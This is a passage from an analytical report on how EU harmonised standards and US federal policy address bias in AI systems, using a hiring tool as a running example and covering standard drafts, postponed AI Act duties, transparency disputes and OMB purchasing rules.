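JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting international standards, which the Commission allows where they are compatible with the Act. The obvious candidate for quality management was ISO/IEC 42001, which companies were already using, but the Commission rejected it because of "foundational differences" from the Act in its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system.

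ISO's management standards treat risk mainly as uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its objectives. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the harm it covers is to people's health, safety or rights. Suppose a vendor learns that its hiring tool misses many good applicants from a small minority. Few of those applicants will find out, so the danger to the vendor's sales and reputation is slight. A management system built around the vendor's objectives could therefore rank the problem low, even though the harm to the applicants is the same whether or not they find out.

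The contrast is only partial, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how their systems affect people. The JRC thought some of the standard's clauses could be reused, and CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18286* (2025) has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company already certified to that standard does not have to start again. CEN and CENELEC also put ISO/IEC 42001 to a vote as a European standard, though ETUC notes that they did not intend it to have legal effect under the Act.

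### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays to the Commission. According to the JRC, the committee had struggled to agree on which new standards to write and how much each should cover. The decision that existing international standards did not suit the Act added to the work, because Europe had to write the most important documents itself.

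The 2025 request moved the deadline for the standards to 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission issued the request. The standards bodies had two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan was due about a week before the standards. It seems unlikely that anyone expected the bodies to meet the deadline, and they missed it.

Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry* reports that in October 2025 the standards bodies decided to let a draft go straight to publication, without the usual formal vote, if it passed its enquiry. They aimed to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026, according to the same page. EN 18286 did not pass its enquiry, so it went through a formal vote.

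*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems, citing late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities among its reasons. Providers of hiring tools and other systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than before. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on hiring tools were due to begin.

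Postponement spares providers from proving compliance without cited standards, which would have been hardest for small firms. But applicants and borrowers must wait longer for protection, and some of them may wait well beyond 2027. If a vendor lawfully sells even one copy of a hiring tool before the new date, it can keep selling the same model to private employers without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Many vendors update their software often enough that this may happen quickly, but the rule gives them a reason to avoid significant changes.

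The new dates apply even if the remaining draft standards are late again. Providers would then have to comply without them, unless the Commission supplies common specifications or guidance, or the legislators postpone the duties a second time.

### Permission to look for bias

The same regulation eases the shortage of data on group membership that hampers every group fairness measure. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data, such as ethnic origin or religion, to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

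An employer that uses a hiring tool can therefore check the tool's results by ethnic origin, instead of relying on the vendor's tests on other employers' applicants. The employer must first establish that the check is strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also secure the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

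Two of the conditions make good measurement harder. The employer may not give other parties access to the sensitive data, which appears to prevent several employers from pooling their records to get enough people from small groups. The employer must also delete the data, which protects applicants' privacy but may leave an investigator unable to recalculate disputed figures a few years later.

The permission does not require the newly included organisations to check for bias. An employer that suspects a bad result can choose not to calculate it, much as some employers in New York seem to have avoided audits by deciding that the law did not cover their tools. Providers of high-risk systems will have to check once Article 10 applies to them.

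### The first cited standard

In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the quality management standard as the first to support the AI Act. The standard applies to providers in any sector. In the October 2025 draft, "quality" means compliance with the law, whereas in ordinary quality management it also includes satisfying customers.

The draft covers a product's whole life. The provider identifies which legal requirements apply, assigns responsibilities, and sets up procedures for design, testing, data management and dealing with suppliers. After the product goes on sale, the provider monitors its performance, reports serious incidents and corrects failings. The draft defines a complaint as any statement that a system has broken the rules or caused harm, so a letter from a rejected job applicant would qualify. That could be useful, because vendors of hiring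 tools seldom hear from rejected applicants.

Annex ZA links EN 18286 to the Act. The Commission asked for a standard that covered all of Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, and expected it to address much of the technical documentation required by Article 11. It assigned the rules on data and bias in Article 10 to a different area of its request. A vendor that follows EN 18286 should therefore gain a presumption of conformity for how it manages its work, but not for whether its data are representative or its tool treats groups fairly.

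EN 18286 is a process standard. The provider sets its own quality objectives, and the draft's advice on consulting people about their fundamental rights is in an annex that contains only guidance. A vendor whose hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 could follow the standard if its procedures were sound and it could defend the result under the rest of the Act. Small and medium-sized firms may not need to follow all of it, because the 2026 regulation lets them meet the quality management duty in a simplified way.

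The standard also fits poorly with the Commission's preference for requirements on products over requirements on companies, because Article 17 itself regulates how companies work. The checklist's first real trial was therefore on the standard for which its criteria on tests and product properties matter least.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The standards that deal with the systems themselves were less advanced.

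| Draft | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Under revision in February 2026, with a target of 15 June for sending it to the Commission |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft dated November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission for review in February 2026 |

The risk draft went out for comment first. ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Greek standards body, invited comments from 7 May to 30 June 2026. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), adopts the Act's idea of risk as harm to people and states that it is not for managing risks to the organisation.

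Under this draft, a provider first writes a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. It then identifies what could go wrong, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, tests the system and introduces controls in a set order of preference. Finally, it judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable, individually and together. The provider must set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

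Suppose two vendors' hiring tools each miss good applicants from one group 10 percentage points more often than from another. If one vendor has set its limit for this gap at 5 points and the other at 15, the first must improve its tool and the second can sell its own. An assessor could verify both decisions objectively, because each vendor had a clear limit and a measured result.

The sentence about acceptable risk levels closely follows ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices. The approach works reasonably well for devices because a manufacturer can compare its product with detailed standards for particular devices, clinical trials and existing treatments. A vendor of hiring software has much less to compare with. No sector standard defines a normal gap between groups, and nobody knows how many good applicants human recruiters wrongly reject.

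The draft offers some help in two annexes, one on how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights and the other on the evidence behind those criteria. Both are "informative", meaning that users of the standard may ignore them. If the committee required evidence in the binding text, the vendor with the 15-point limit would at least have to explain why it could not meet its competitor's limit of 5.

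### Why representative data are not enough

The dataset draft, prEN 18284, comes closer to measurement. According to ETUC, it covers how developers collect and prepare data and defines metrics for how representative, relevant, complete and correct a dataset is. It applies to training, validation and testing data for any kind of AI.

These qualities matter for fairness, but a dataset can score well on most of them and still produce a biased tool. In the earlier example of the prejudiced supervisors, 100 people in group B would do the job well, but only 50 had good ratings. The records could include every applicant in the right proportions, with no missing entries, and still train the tool on wrong ratings for the other 50. Only a test of correctness could reveal the problem, and it would need evidence from outside the dataset.

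Representative data can also be poor for testing how well a hiring tool works for a minority group. Suppose the minority makes up 5% of applicants and a quarter of its members would do the job well. A representative test set of 5,000 people would include 250 from the minority, of whom about 62 would be good workers. If the tool missed 20% of those workers, the margin of error on that rate would be about 10 percentage points either way. Halving the margin would require about 1,000 people from the minority. The developer could collect around 20,000 representative records to reach that number, or deliberately include more people from the minority in a much smaller set. A standard that rewarded only representativeness would discourage the second, more efficient approach.

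The JRC had asked for data measures tailored to the risks of each system. Under that approach, a developer worried about errors for small groups could justify a test set that over-represents them, as long as the developer weighted any overall figures suitably.

### The bias draft

The most important standard for fairness is prEN 18283, which covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. In January 2026 experts spent three days in Delft reviewing it and the dataset draft, and hoped to send both to the Commission by mid-June. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a listing from the German standards body DIN, includes an English version of prEN 18283 dated November 2026, which suggests that the draft had reached public enquiry or was about to.

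The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. The draft bias standard must still pass the enquiry, and even under the shortened procedure the Commission must assess the result before citing it. EN 18286 took about a year to go from a draft for comment to citation. On a similar schedule, the bias standard would be ready in late 2027, only weeks before the duties begin to apply to hiring tools, and the Commission would need to extend or replace its request.

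According to the abstract StandICT.eu published for *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, the draft sets requirements for assessing and treating bias in any data used to build or assess a system, as well as bias from the algorithm's design. This breadth is welcome because it covers the cutoff and other design choices that a standard on datasets alone would miss.

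The abstract does not specify a fairness measure or a limit on the difference between groups. The related risk draft lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable, so the provider will probably also set the threshold for acceptable bias, unless the bias standard overrides that general rule. JTC 21 keeps its working documents confidential, so outsiders can examine the detailed requirements only once the draft reaches public enquiry.

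The abstract ties "unwanted" bias to what the provider and the deployer have specified for the system, in the context of the AI Act, and this wording could decide how much the standard achieves. Some limit of this kind makes sense, because a hiring tool is supposed to favour people who can do the job, and a standard that treated every difference in outcomes as a fault would be unworkable. But if the specification defines which bias is unwanted, the provider can determine the result when it writes the specification.

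The table applies four possible specifications to the hiring tool.

| What the specification requires | Result for groups A and B | Unwanted bias? |
|---|---:|---|
| Find the same share of good applicants in each group | 80% and 80% | No |
| Be right equally often about the people it picks | 80% and 80% | No |
| Pick the same share of each group | 50% and 25% | Yes |
| Wrongly pick the same share of unsuitable people | 20% and 6.7% | Yes |

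A vendor that wrote either of the first two specifications could report no unwanted bias, even though the tool fails the demographic disparity test that European judges have used. The same result can also be acceptable to the vendor or the employer but unwanted by the other, if the vendor specifies that the tool must find the same share of good applicants in each group and the employer has promised equal selection rates.

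A specification could also include a preference that harms a group without naming it, such as the preference for long continuous service in ISO/IEC's example. A vendor that deliberately included such a rule might argue that any resulting bias was intended and therefore outside the standard. A reviewer of the vendor's records could see the rule but might not be able to fault it.

This argument has legal limits. Article 10 covers biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not the provider wants them, and the abstract refers to the context of the Act. The abstract also says that the draft "includes" unwanted bias, so it may cover other kinds too. If the final standard covered only biases that providers and deployers do not want, it would cover only part of Article 10. Annex ZA would have to state this, and the presumption of conformity would be correspondingly narrower. The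 presumption also applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still sue under national equality law, where an employer's lack of intent is no defence to a claim of indirect discrimination.

The drafters could borrow from ISO/IEC TS 12791, which CEN and CENELEC have adopted and which requires organisations to set limits before testing and explain differences between groups. *Standardised bias?* points out that this is a technical specification, not a standard, so it cannot serve as a harmonised standard as it stands. Its requirements would be a reasonable minimum for the new standard. Adding a short list of figures that every provider must report, whatever its specification, would prevent a vendor from showing only the rows of the table above that make its tool look good.

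### Accuracy and robustness

The Commission was more specific about accuracy than about bias. Providers must select, declare and reliably measure accuracy metrics and levels, and must check that these work. The Commission defines accuracy as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. For example, if only 5% of applicants are suitable, a hiring program that rejects everyone has a statistical accuracy of 95% but never finds a suitable applicant.

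Where there is good reason, the standards may also set metrics and "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system. This provision of the request most clearly allows a pass mark. The committee could, for instance, set different minimum detection rates for different medical uses. If the standards set no level, the provider chooses one, as it does for risk, but must declare the figure. Buyers can then compare products, and market pressure may partly substitute for a pass mark.

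An overall accuracy figure can hide differences between groups. The hiring tool decides correctly for 340 of its 400 applicants, or 85%, but the rate is 80% for group A and 90% for group B. Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to describe, when appropriate, how a system performs for particular groups. The accuracy standard could require separate figures for each group whenever a system makes decisions about people. Those figures would reveal differences in error rates even if the bias standard let the provider choose the fairness measure.

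The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, also has more measurement work to build on than the bias draft. By February 2026, national bodies had approved, with comments, a companion document on evaluating systems that process language, including quantitative metrics. ISO and IEC were voting on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

Robustness is well suited to reproducible testing because the tester often does not need to know the right answer. A laboratory could change the layout of 400 CVs but not the content, run the hiring tool again and count the changed decisions. If eight changed, the rate would be 2%, and another laboratory with the same files and software could check it. Someone would still have to decide whether 2% was too many, but few people would argue that layout should affect who gets a job.

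The same procedure can test for one form of bias. If the laboratory changes only the applicants' names, from ones common in group A to ones common in group B, any systematic shift in the decisions suggests that the tool responds to group membership. The test needs no sensitive data about real applicants and no record of who would do the job well. It would miss a tool that ignores names but disadvantages group B through schooling, postcodes or gaps in employment, so a provider would also have to compare the groups' actual results.

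## Should private standards bodies settle questions of fairness? The European dispute, 2016 to 2026

A hiring tool can look fair if we compare how many good applicants it misses in each group, and unfair if we compare how many people it picks from each. No experiment can show which comparison should count, because that depends on what employers owe to applicants. Setting an acceptable gap between groups is also partly a value judgement. If a European standard settles these questions, private organisations will have made those judgements, and the law will presume that vendors who follow the standard comply.

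Since 1985, the EU has relied on standards bodies to supply the technical detail for its laws, on the understanding that legislators would make the political decisions. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives the example of boats. EU law sets a maximum noise level in decibels, and engineers work out how to measure the noise and build quieter boats. The AI Act sets no comparable limit for bias. Standards bodies would be making a political choice if they set one, but Galvagna points out that if they don't, the choice generally falls to individual companies.

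### Two rulings on the status of standards

*James Elliott Construction* began with a dispute over crushed stone that had damaged a building in Dublin. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether the EU court had jurisdiction to interpret the harmonised standard that covered the stone. In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it did, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it and compliance is voluntary. The Court also expected the Commission to subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring".

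Both sides of the dispute over AI standards can use this ruling. Defenders can argue that standards bodies don't have the final say, because a national court could ask the Court of Justice what an unclear phrase in a cited standard on bias means. Critics reply that rules with the force of law should be made as openly as law. Ho-Dac (2023) notes in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that standards go through no democratic debate and that the Official Journal does not print their full text.

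The second ruling dealt with access to that text. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell, and the Commission had refused. In March 2024 the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they had legal effects. On that reasoning, anyone should now be able to obtain EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission cited in October 2026.

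The ruling did not settle whether the public may see how a standard was drafted. The European Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions fall outside the ruling. It adds that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho observed in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. These records may reveal more about fairness than the finished text does, since they could show which measures the drafters rejected and who opposed them.

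### The case against private drafting

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius set out much of the critics' case in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They argued that standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would write the real rules, and that providers would assess themselves against those rules.

The draft standard on bias gives some support to the point about expertise. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a set of slides by Davenport, the convenor of one of the committee's working groups, outlined the draft and marked the section on measures of bias "help welcomed". Asking for help was sensible, but drafters would also decide in this section what counts as bias. Knowing how to calculate a false negative rate does not give someone special authority to say that it matters more than a selection rate.

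Adding human rights lawyers to the committee would improve the drafts but not fully answer this objection, because lawyers have no mandate to make political choices either. Galvagna concludes that wider participation is unlikely to give drafters the political and legal guidance they need.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, focuses on who takes part in setting standards. In *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), the group objects that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights and fairness, after decades in which they covered matters such as machine safety. In *Bias baked in* (2025), it argues that technology companies are writing the rules for their own products.

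Companies have an interest in the result, because a vendor pays far less under a standard that lets each vendor choose its own fairness measure and limit than under one that sets a demanding limit for everybody. But a vague standard doesn't prove that companies captured the committee. *Standardised bias?* suggests that people with such different interests may be unable to agree, in which case a committee that works by consensus would tend to leave the hard questions open, whoever sat on it.

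Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because CEN and CENELEC publish neither the minutes nor a list of participants. Their code of conduct also asks experts not to reveal who other participants are or whom they work for, unless the information is in official minutes or the person agrees. If a consultant proposed a lenient clause on bias, the public would not learn who had proposed it or which client was paying.

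Taking part is also difficult for civil society. Most of the experts Galvagna interviewed described prohibitive barriers, including the time required, the complexity of the procedures and the dominance of industry. She interviewed only a few people, partly because she could not find out who the committee's experts were. But the Commission's own evaluation of the standards system reached a similar conclusion, citing the length of the process, its cost and a lack of relevant skills.

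### The case for it

Companies have much of the knowledge that a good standard needs. Their engineers know which records a hiring system keeps, how often its developers change the model and which tests would be too slow to run before each release. A standard written without them might look strict but be impossible to apply. The Commission also points out that companies are the main users of harmonised standards, and considers it reasonable for companies to help write them. This is a strong argument for involving industry in test procedures, but a weaker one for involving it in deciding how large a gap between groups is acceptable, because a vendor's engineer knows no more about what is fair than a rejected applicant does.

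Ho-Dac, a volunteer expert on France's AI standards committee, makes a more positive case. The AI Act treats damage to fundamental rights as one of the risks that providers must reduce, so a risk standard that ignored rights would be incomplete. A standard can also draw engineers' attention to rights they would otherwise think little about. Harmonised standards exist to support the law, so she does not think the legislature is giving up its role by relying on them, though she accepts that some criticisms of the process are valid.

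The Commission's main defence is that it supervises the process and can refuse to cite the resulting standards. CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months, including on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part. The Commission has used its powers, rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 and critically reviewing the drafts in 2025. The technology industry has complained that it goes too far. In *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE asks the Commission to stop applying "subjective criteria" that contradict the consensus among drafters.

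However, supervision is least effective on the value judgements. The Commission says it may check that a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law, but may not otherwise interfere with its technical content. To reject a standard that allowed a 15-point gap between groups, it would have to show that the gap conflicted with the Act, which sets no numerical limit. Member states and the European Parliament face the same difficulty if they object, and the Commission decides the outcome.

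Civil society groups also take part in the committee's work. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. The trade unions' confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, participates too. The convenor of the working group responsible for the risk management standard comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. The EU helps to pay for this work. Its grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions' confederation, but this money has to cover all their work on standards, from toys to machinery.

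### Two counts of the same committee

The critics and the Commission have each cited figures on the committee's membership. There was no public list, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own and identified 143 participants. According to Euronews (2025), 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Civil society accounted for 9%, or about 13 people, while Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google had at least 13 between them.

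The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) addressed the campaigners' findings. It acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", but put the number of registered experts at more than 200. The committee's inclusiveness task group sent out a questionnaire in March 2025. In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

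The two counts may differ partly because the Observatory missed at least 57 of the registered experts, enough to give either side a majority. How consultants are classified could also reverse the result, because a self-employed consultant might tick "independent" on a questionnaire. The table shows how much each factor could matter, assuming exactly 200 registered experts.

| Way of counting | Industry | Everyone else |
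|---|---:|---:|
| The Observatory's count, with consultants as industry | 78 of 143 (55%) | 65 of 143 (45%) |
| The same people, with consultants as independents | 54 of 143 (38%) | 89 of 143 (62%) |
| All 200, if the 57 missing experts were all from industry | 135 of 200 (67.5%) | 65 of 200 (32.5%) |
| All 200, if none of the 57 were from industry | 78 of 200 (39%) | 122 of 200 (61%) |

A questionnaire also covers only the people who answer it, and those who care about inclusiveness may be more likely to reply. If 110 of the 200 experts came from industry, and 40% of them replied compared with 60% of the others, the results would show 44 people from industry and 54 others. Industry would then make up about 45% of respondents, despite being 55% of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate, and the results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform. The membership may also have changed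 between the two counts.

The official register records only which national standards body appointed each expert, so it cannot settle the question. Publishing each person's employer, and each consultant's clients, would settle it with little effort. Even then, counts of experts by affiliation would be a poor guide to influence. An engineer whose employer pays for two days a week on a draft can shape it more than three volunteers who join the occasional call, and national standards bodies, not the experts, cast the final vote.

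### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that drafts the risk and quality management standards. It complained to the European Ombudsman in July. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the affiliations. Several of its officials have access to the committee's folders on CEN-CENELEC's platform, but the Commission regards the documents there as belonging to the standards bodies.

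The complaint asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. Under these rules, the Commission would publish the experts' affiliations, consultants would name their clients, the minutes and working documents would be public, and the committee would have a better balance of interests. The Commission replied that members of its expert groups must have no conflict of interest, and that this rule would exclude any company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but it does not justify keeping affiliations secret, because publicly naming an engineer's employer does not exclude the engineer.

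Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025. After reading the Commission's reply and inspecting its documents, she wrote in April 2026 that important issues remained. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, gave standards a "meaningful substantive review" before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation.

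The European Ombudsman nevertheless stressed that the procedures should be transparent, because harmonised standards play a key role in putting EU law into effect. She encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. Her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, has this request as its headline.

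The Ombudsman's decision is a success for the Commission on supervision. It does not settle whether standards bodies should choose fairness measures, because the Ombudsman examines the conduct of EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. She also cannot compel the Commission to follow her suggestions.

The Commission had already proposed some changes before she decided. Its proposal would replace the EU's 2012 regulation on standards and add new requirements on transparency and inclusivity. Adach (2026) welcomes it in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an article for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, so it may come too late to affect the first standard on bias.

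### Who else could decide

Critics have proposed several ways to take value judgements away from standards bodies. One is for the Commission to write common specifications, the official substitute for harmonised standards. A specification could, for example, require that a hiring tool's false negative rates for any two groups differ by no more than 5 percentage points. Galvagna recommends common specifications where standards neglect fundamental rights, and a public benchmarking institute to address questions the committee avoids. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports a similar call for a "twin track", in which the Commission would preside over the drafting of standards that support digital laws. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC,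 calls for a system in which "no delegation of lawmaking takes place".

If the Commission wrote the specification, the choice would belong to an institution that answers to Parliament, and member states would vote on the text. But the Commission would lack the same evidence as the standards bodies, since nobody knows what gap between groups is normal or achievable in hiring. It would probably have to ask the same companies for that evidence. A specification for one use, such as screening job applicants, would be more realistic than a general one, and closer to the decibel limit for boats.

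Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a different solution in 2024, "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would specify minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, and the people affected by a system or responsible for using it locally would judge the results. The hiring tool's vendor would have to disclose the gap in selection rates as well as the equal false negative rates, and an employer, works council or court could decide whether the gap was acceptable.

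Disclosure reduces the standards bodies' power over values, although they would still choose which figures to require. It works only if somebody reads the figures and can act on them. The local decision-maker will often be the employer, who may care more about filling jobs cheaply than about the gap. In New York, the student investigators found very few of the audit reports they looked for, so a European disclosure rule would need inspectors as well as a standard.

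Equality bodies, the public agencies that help people enforce discrimination law, could supply some of that scrutiny. They have the expertise in rights and the public mandate that critics say standards committees lack. *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe, calls for involving them in testing and monitoring AI systems. Two EU directives of 2024 aim to strengthen equality bodies' powers and resources.

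At present, equality bodies often cannot find out which systems are in use. Xenidis describes how French campaigners asked for details of a system that scores families receiving benefits. They obtained only the source code of earlier versions and partly redacted lists of variables. Equality bodies will also depend on the records that the standards require providers to keep, so they have good reason to influence the drafts. Equinet can already do that as one participant among many. The Commission could give equality bodies more influence by asking them to publish an opinion on the bias standard before it decides whether to cite it.

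The remaining option is to restrict standards to process and leave the value judgements to regulators and courts. *Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma in which standards are either too vague to help providers or too prescriptive to suit the variety of AI systems and social values. Process standards would ease this dilemma because they could specify precisely how to measure and document a gap in outcomes between groups without limiting its size. In practice, though, the vendor would choose the limit first, and a court would consider it only if a rejected applicant discovered the problem and could afford to sue.

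The presumption of conformity makes this worse. If a process standard claimed to cover all of the Act's rules on bias, a vendor that followed the process but chose a lenient limit would be presumed to comply with those rules, even though the standard had left open how strict the limit must be.

The drafters could avoid this in Annex ZA, which defines how far the presumption extends. The annex could state that the standard covers how a provider measures and reports bias, but not whether the result is acceptable. A regulator could then challenge a vendor's 15-point limit without first rebutting a presumption in the vendor's favour. Vendors would dislike losing legal certainty where they most want it. But if regulators published their decisions, later vendors would gradually learn which gaps were acceptable, and public authorities would have set the limits.

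## The United States redefines bias and turns to direct testing, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the American government changed what it meant by "bias" in AI. Under President Biden, the word had mostly referred to systems that treat some groups worse than others. President Trump's administration was more concerned about chatbots that favour one side in politics. It addressed this concern in an executive order, then in official guidance and then in purchase contracts, but no standards body wrote a test for it. On safety, the administration moved towards testing individual models and kept the most important criteria secret.

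### The instruction to edit NIST's framework

In January 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14110 and, three days later, signed Executive Order 14179. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) describes the new order's aim as advancing American "global AI dominance". The memorandum replaced the March 2024 rules on agencies' own use of AI.

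The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to the archived text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), NIST was to revise its risk framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan's stated aims were to protect free speech and to ensure that AI the government buys reflects truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

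The instruction lists subjects rather than provisions, so its effect on fairness depends on how NIST interprets it. NIST will presumably remove the framework category under which organisations prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in their workforce. Measure 2.11, under which an organisation evaluates fairness and bias, uses none of the listed terms. NIST could leave it unchanged, or it could interpret the instruction broadly and also cut the Playbook's advice on comparing groups.

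In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its upcoming work, and in August it still described the revision as in progress. No revised version appears to have come out by early December, more than 16 months after the instruction. A few deletions should not take that long, so NIST is probably either rewriting more than the plan asked for or giving the task low priority. Organisations are still using the 2023 text.

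### From an executive order to a purchase contract

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the American founders, and a chatbot that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. It attributes these outputs to the ideology of diversity, equity and inclusion, in which it includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism.

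NIST's 2022 report named systemic and human bias as two of the three kinds that affect AI systems. Three years later, a developer who had adjusted a chatbot to correct for systemic bias might find that a government customer considered the adjustment itself biased. The new position matched Executive Order 14281, which had turned federal policy against disparate-impact liability three months earlier.

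Executive Order 14319 sets two principles for the large language models that the government buys, both quoted in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

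The neutrality principle covers both a chatbot's answers and its developer's intent. Testing can show that the answers lean to one side, but not that the developer intended the lean, which may come from the training text. If a developer tells users about a deliberate slant, the chatbot seems to meet the rule on developers but not the requirement to be a neutral tool.

OMB's memorandum M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025, turns the principles into duties for agencies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article about two earlier memoranda, calls such documents "intermediate instruments" because they convert principles into procedures. Agencies must include terms on both principles in any new order for a language model. They should also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, before using any option to extend. By 11 March 2026 they had to give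 their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

### The evidence a vendor must supply

OMB divides the evidence into a minimum agencies must request and extra information they may request. The table gives the minimum and the most relevant extras.

| Evidence | Must the agency request it? | What it could reveal about political bias |
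|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Which uses the developer forbids |
| Summary card for the model, system or data | Yes | How the developer trained and tested the model, sometimes with benchmark scores |
| Guides for users | Yes | Very little |
| A way to send feedback | Yes | Complaints, once people are using the model |
| The developer's standing instructions to the model, and its content filters | No | Rules that could slant the answers |
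| Results and methods of the vendor's bias evaluations | No | Measured bias, on a test that the vendor chose |
| Changes made to comply with other governments' rules | No | Whether foreign or state law has influenced the answers |

OMB lets each agency decide whether to ask vendors to measure and disclose political bias, and an agency that asks only for the minimum may receive no measurement. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated the requirement when it reported that vendors would have to do both. The title of Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes the policy better.

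M-26-04 sets no measure of political bias and no pass mark. The only method it gives as an example is testing pairs of prompts on political topics. OMB leaves the development of general-purpose metrics and standards outside the memorandum's scope and doesn't ask NIST to write a test for American models. Two agencies could therefore receive the same documents about the same chatbot and reach opposite conclusions.

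The penalty is more definite than the test. Agencies should make the relevant terms "material to eligibility and payment" so they can end a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor must then pay the cost of removing the model. But the memorandum does not specify what result would be acceptable, so a vendor could reasonably raise that question when disputing a complaint.

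Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The problem with existing contracts will shrink as they come up for renewal. Self-evaluation is the more serious weakness, but OMB had practical reasons for accepting it. Many agencies buy models through resellers that know little about how the developer trained them, and OMB wanted to avoid forcing companies to reveal trade secrets.

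The optional question about other governments' rules could affect work on discrimination. If a developer adjusts a model's answers about job applicants to comply with the EU's AI Act, an American agency could ask it to disclose the adjustment. The question would not prohibit the adjustment, but a company competing for federal contracts might worry about how a buyer would interpret the disclosure.

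### How developers measure political bias

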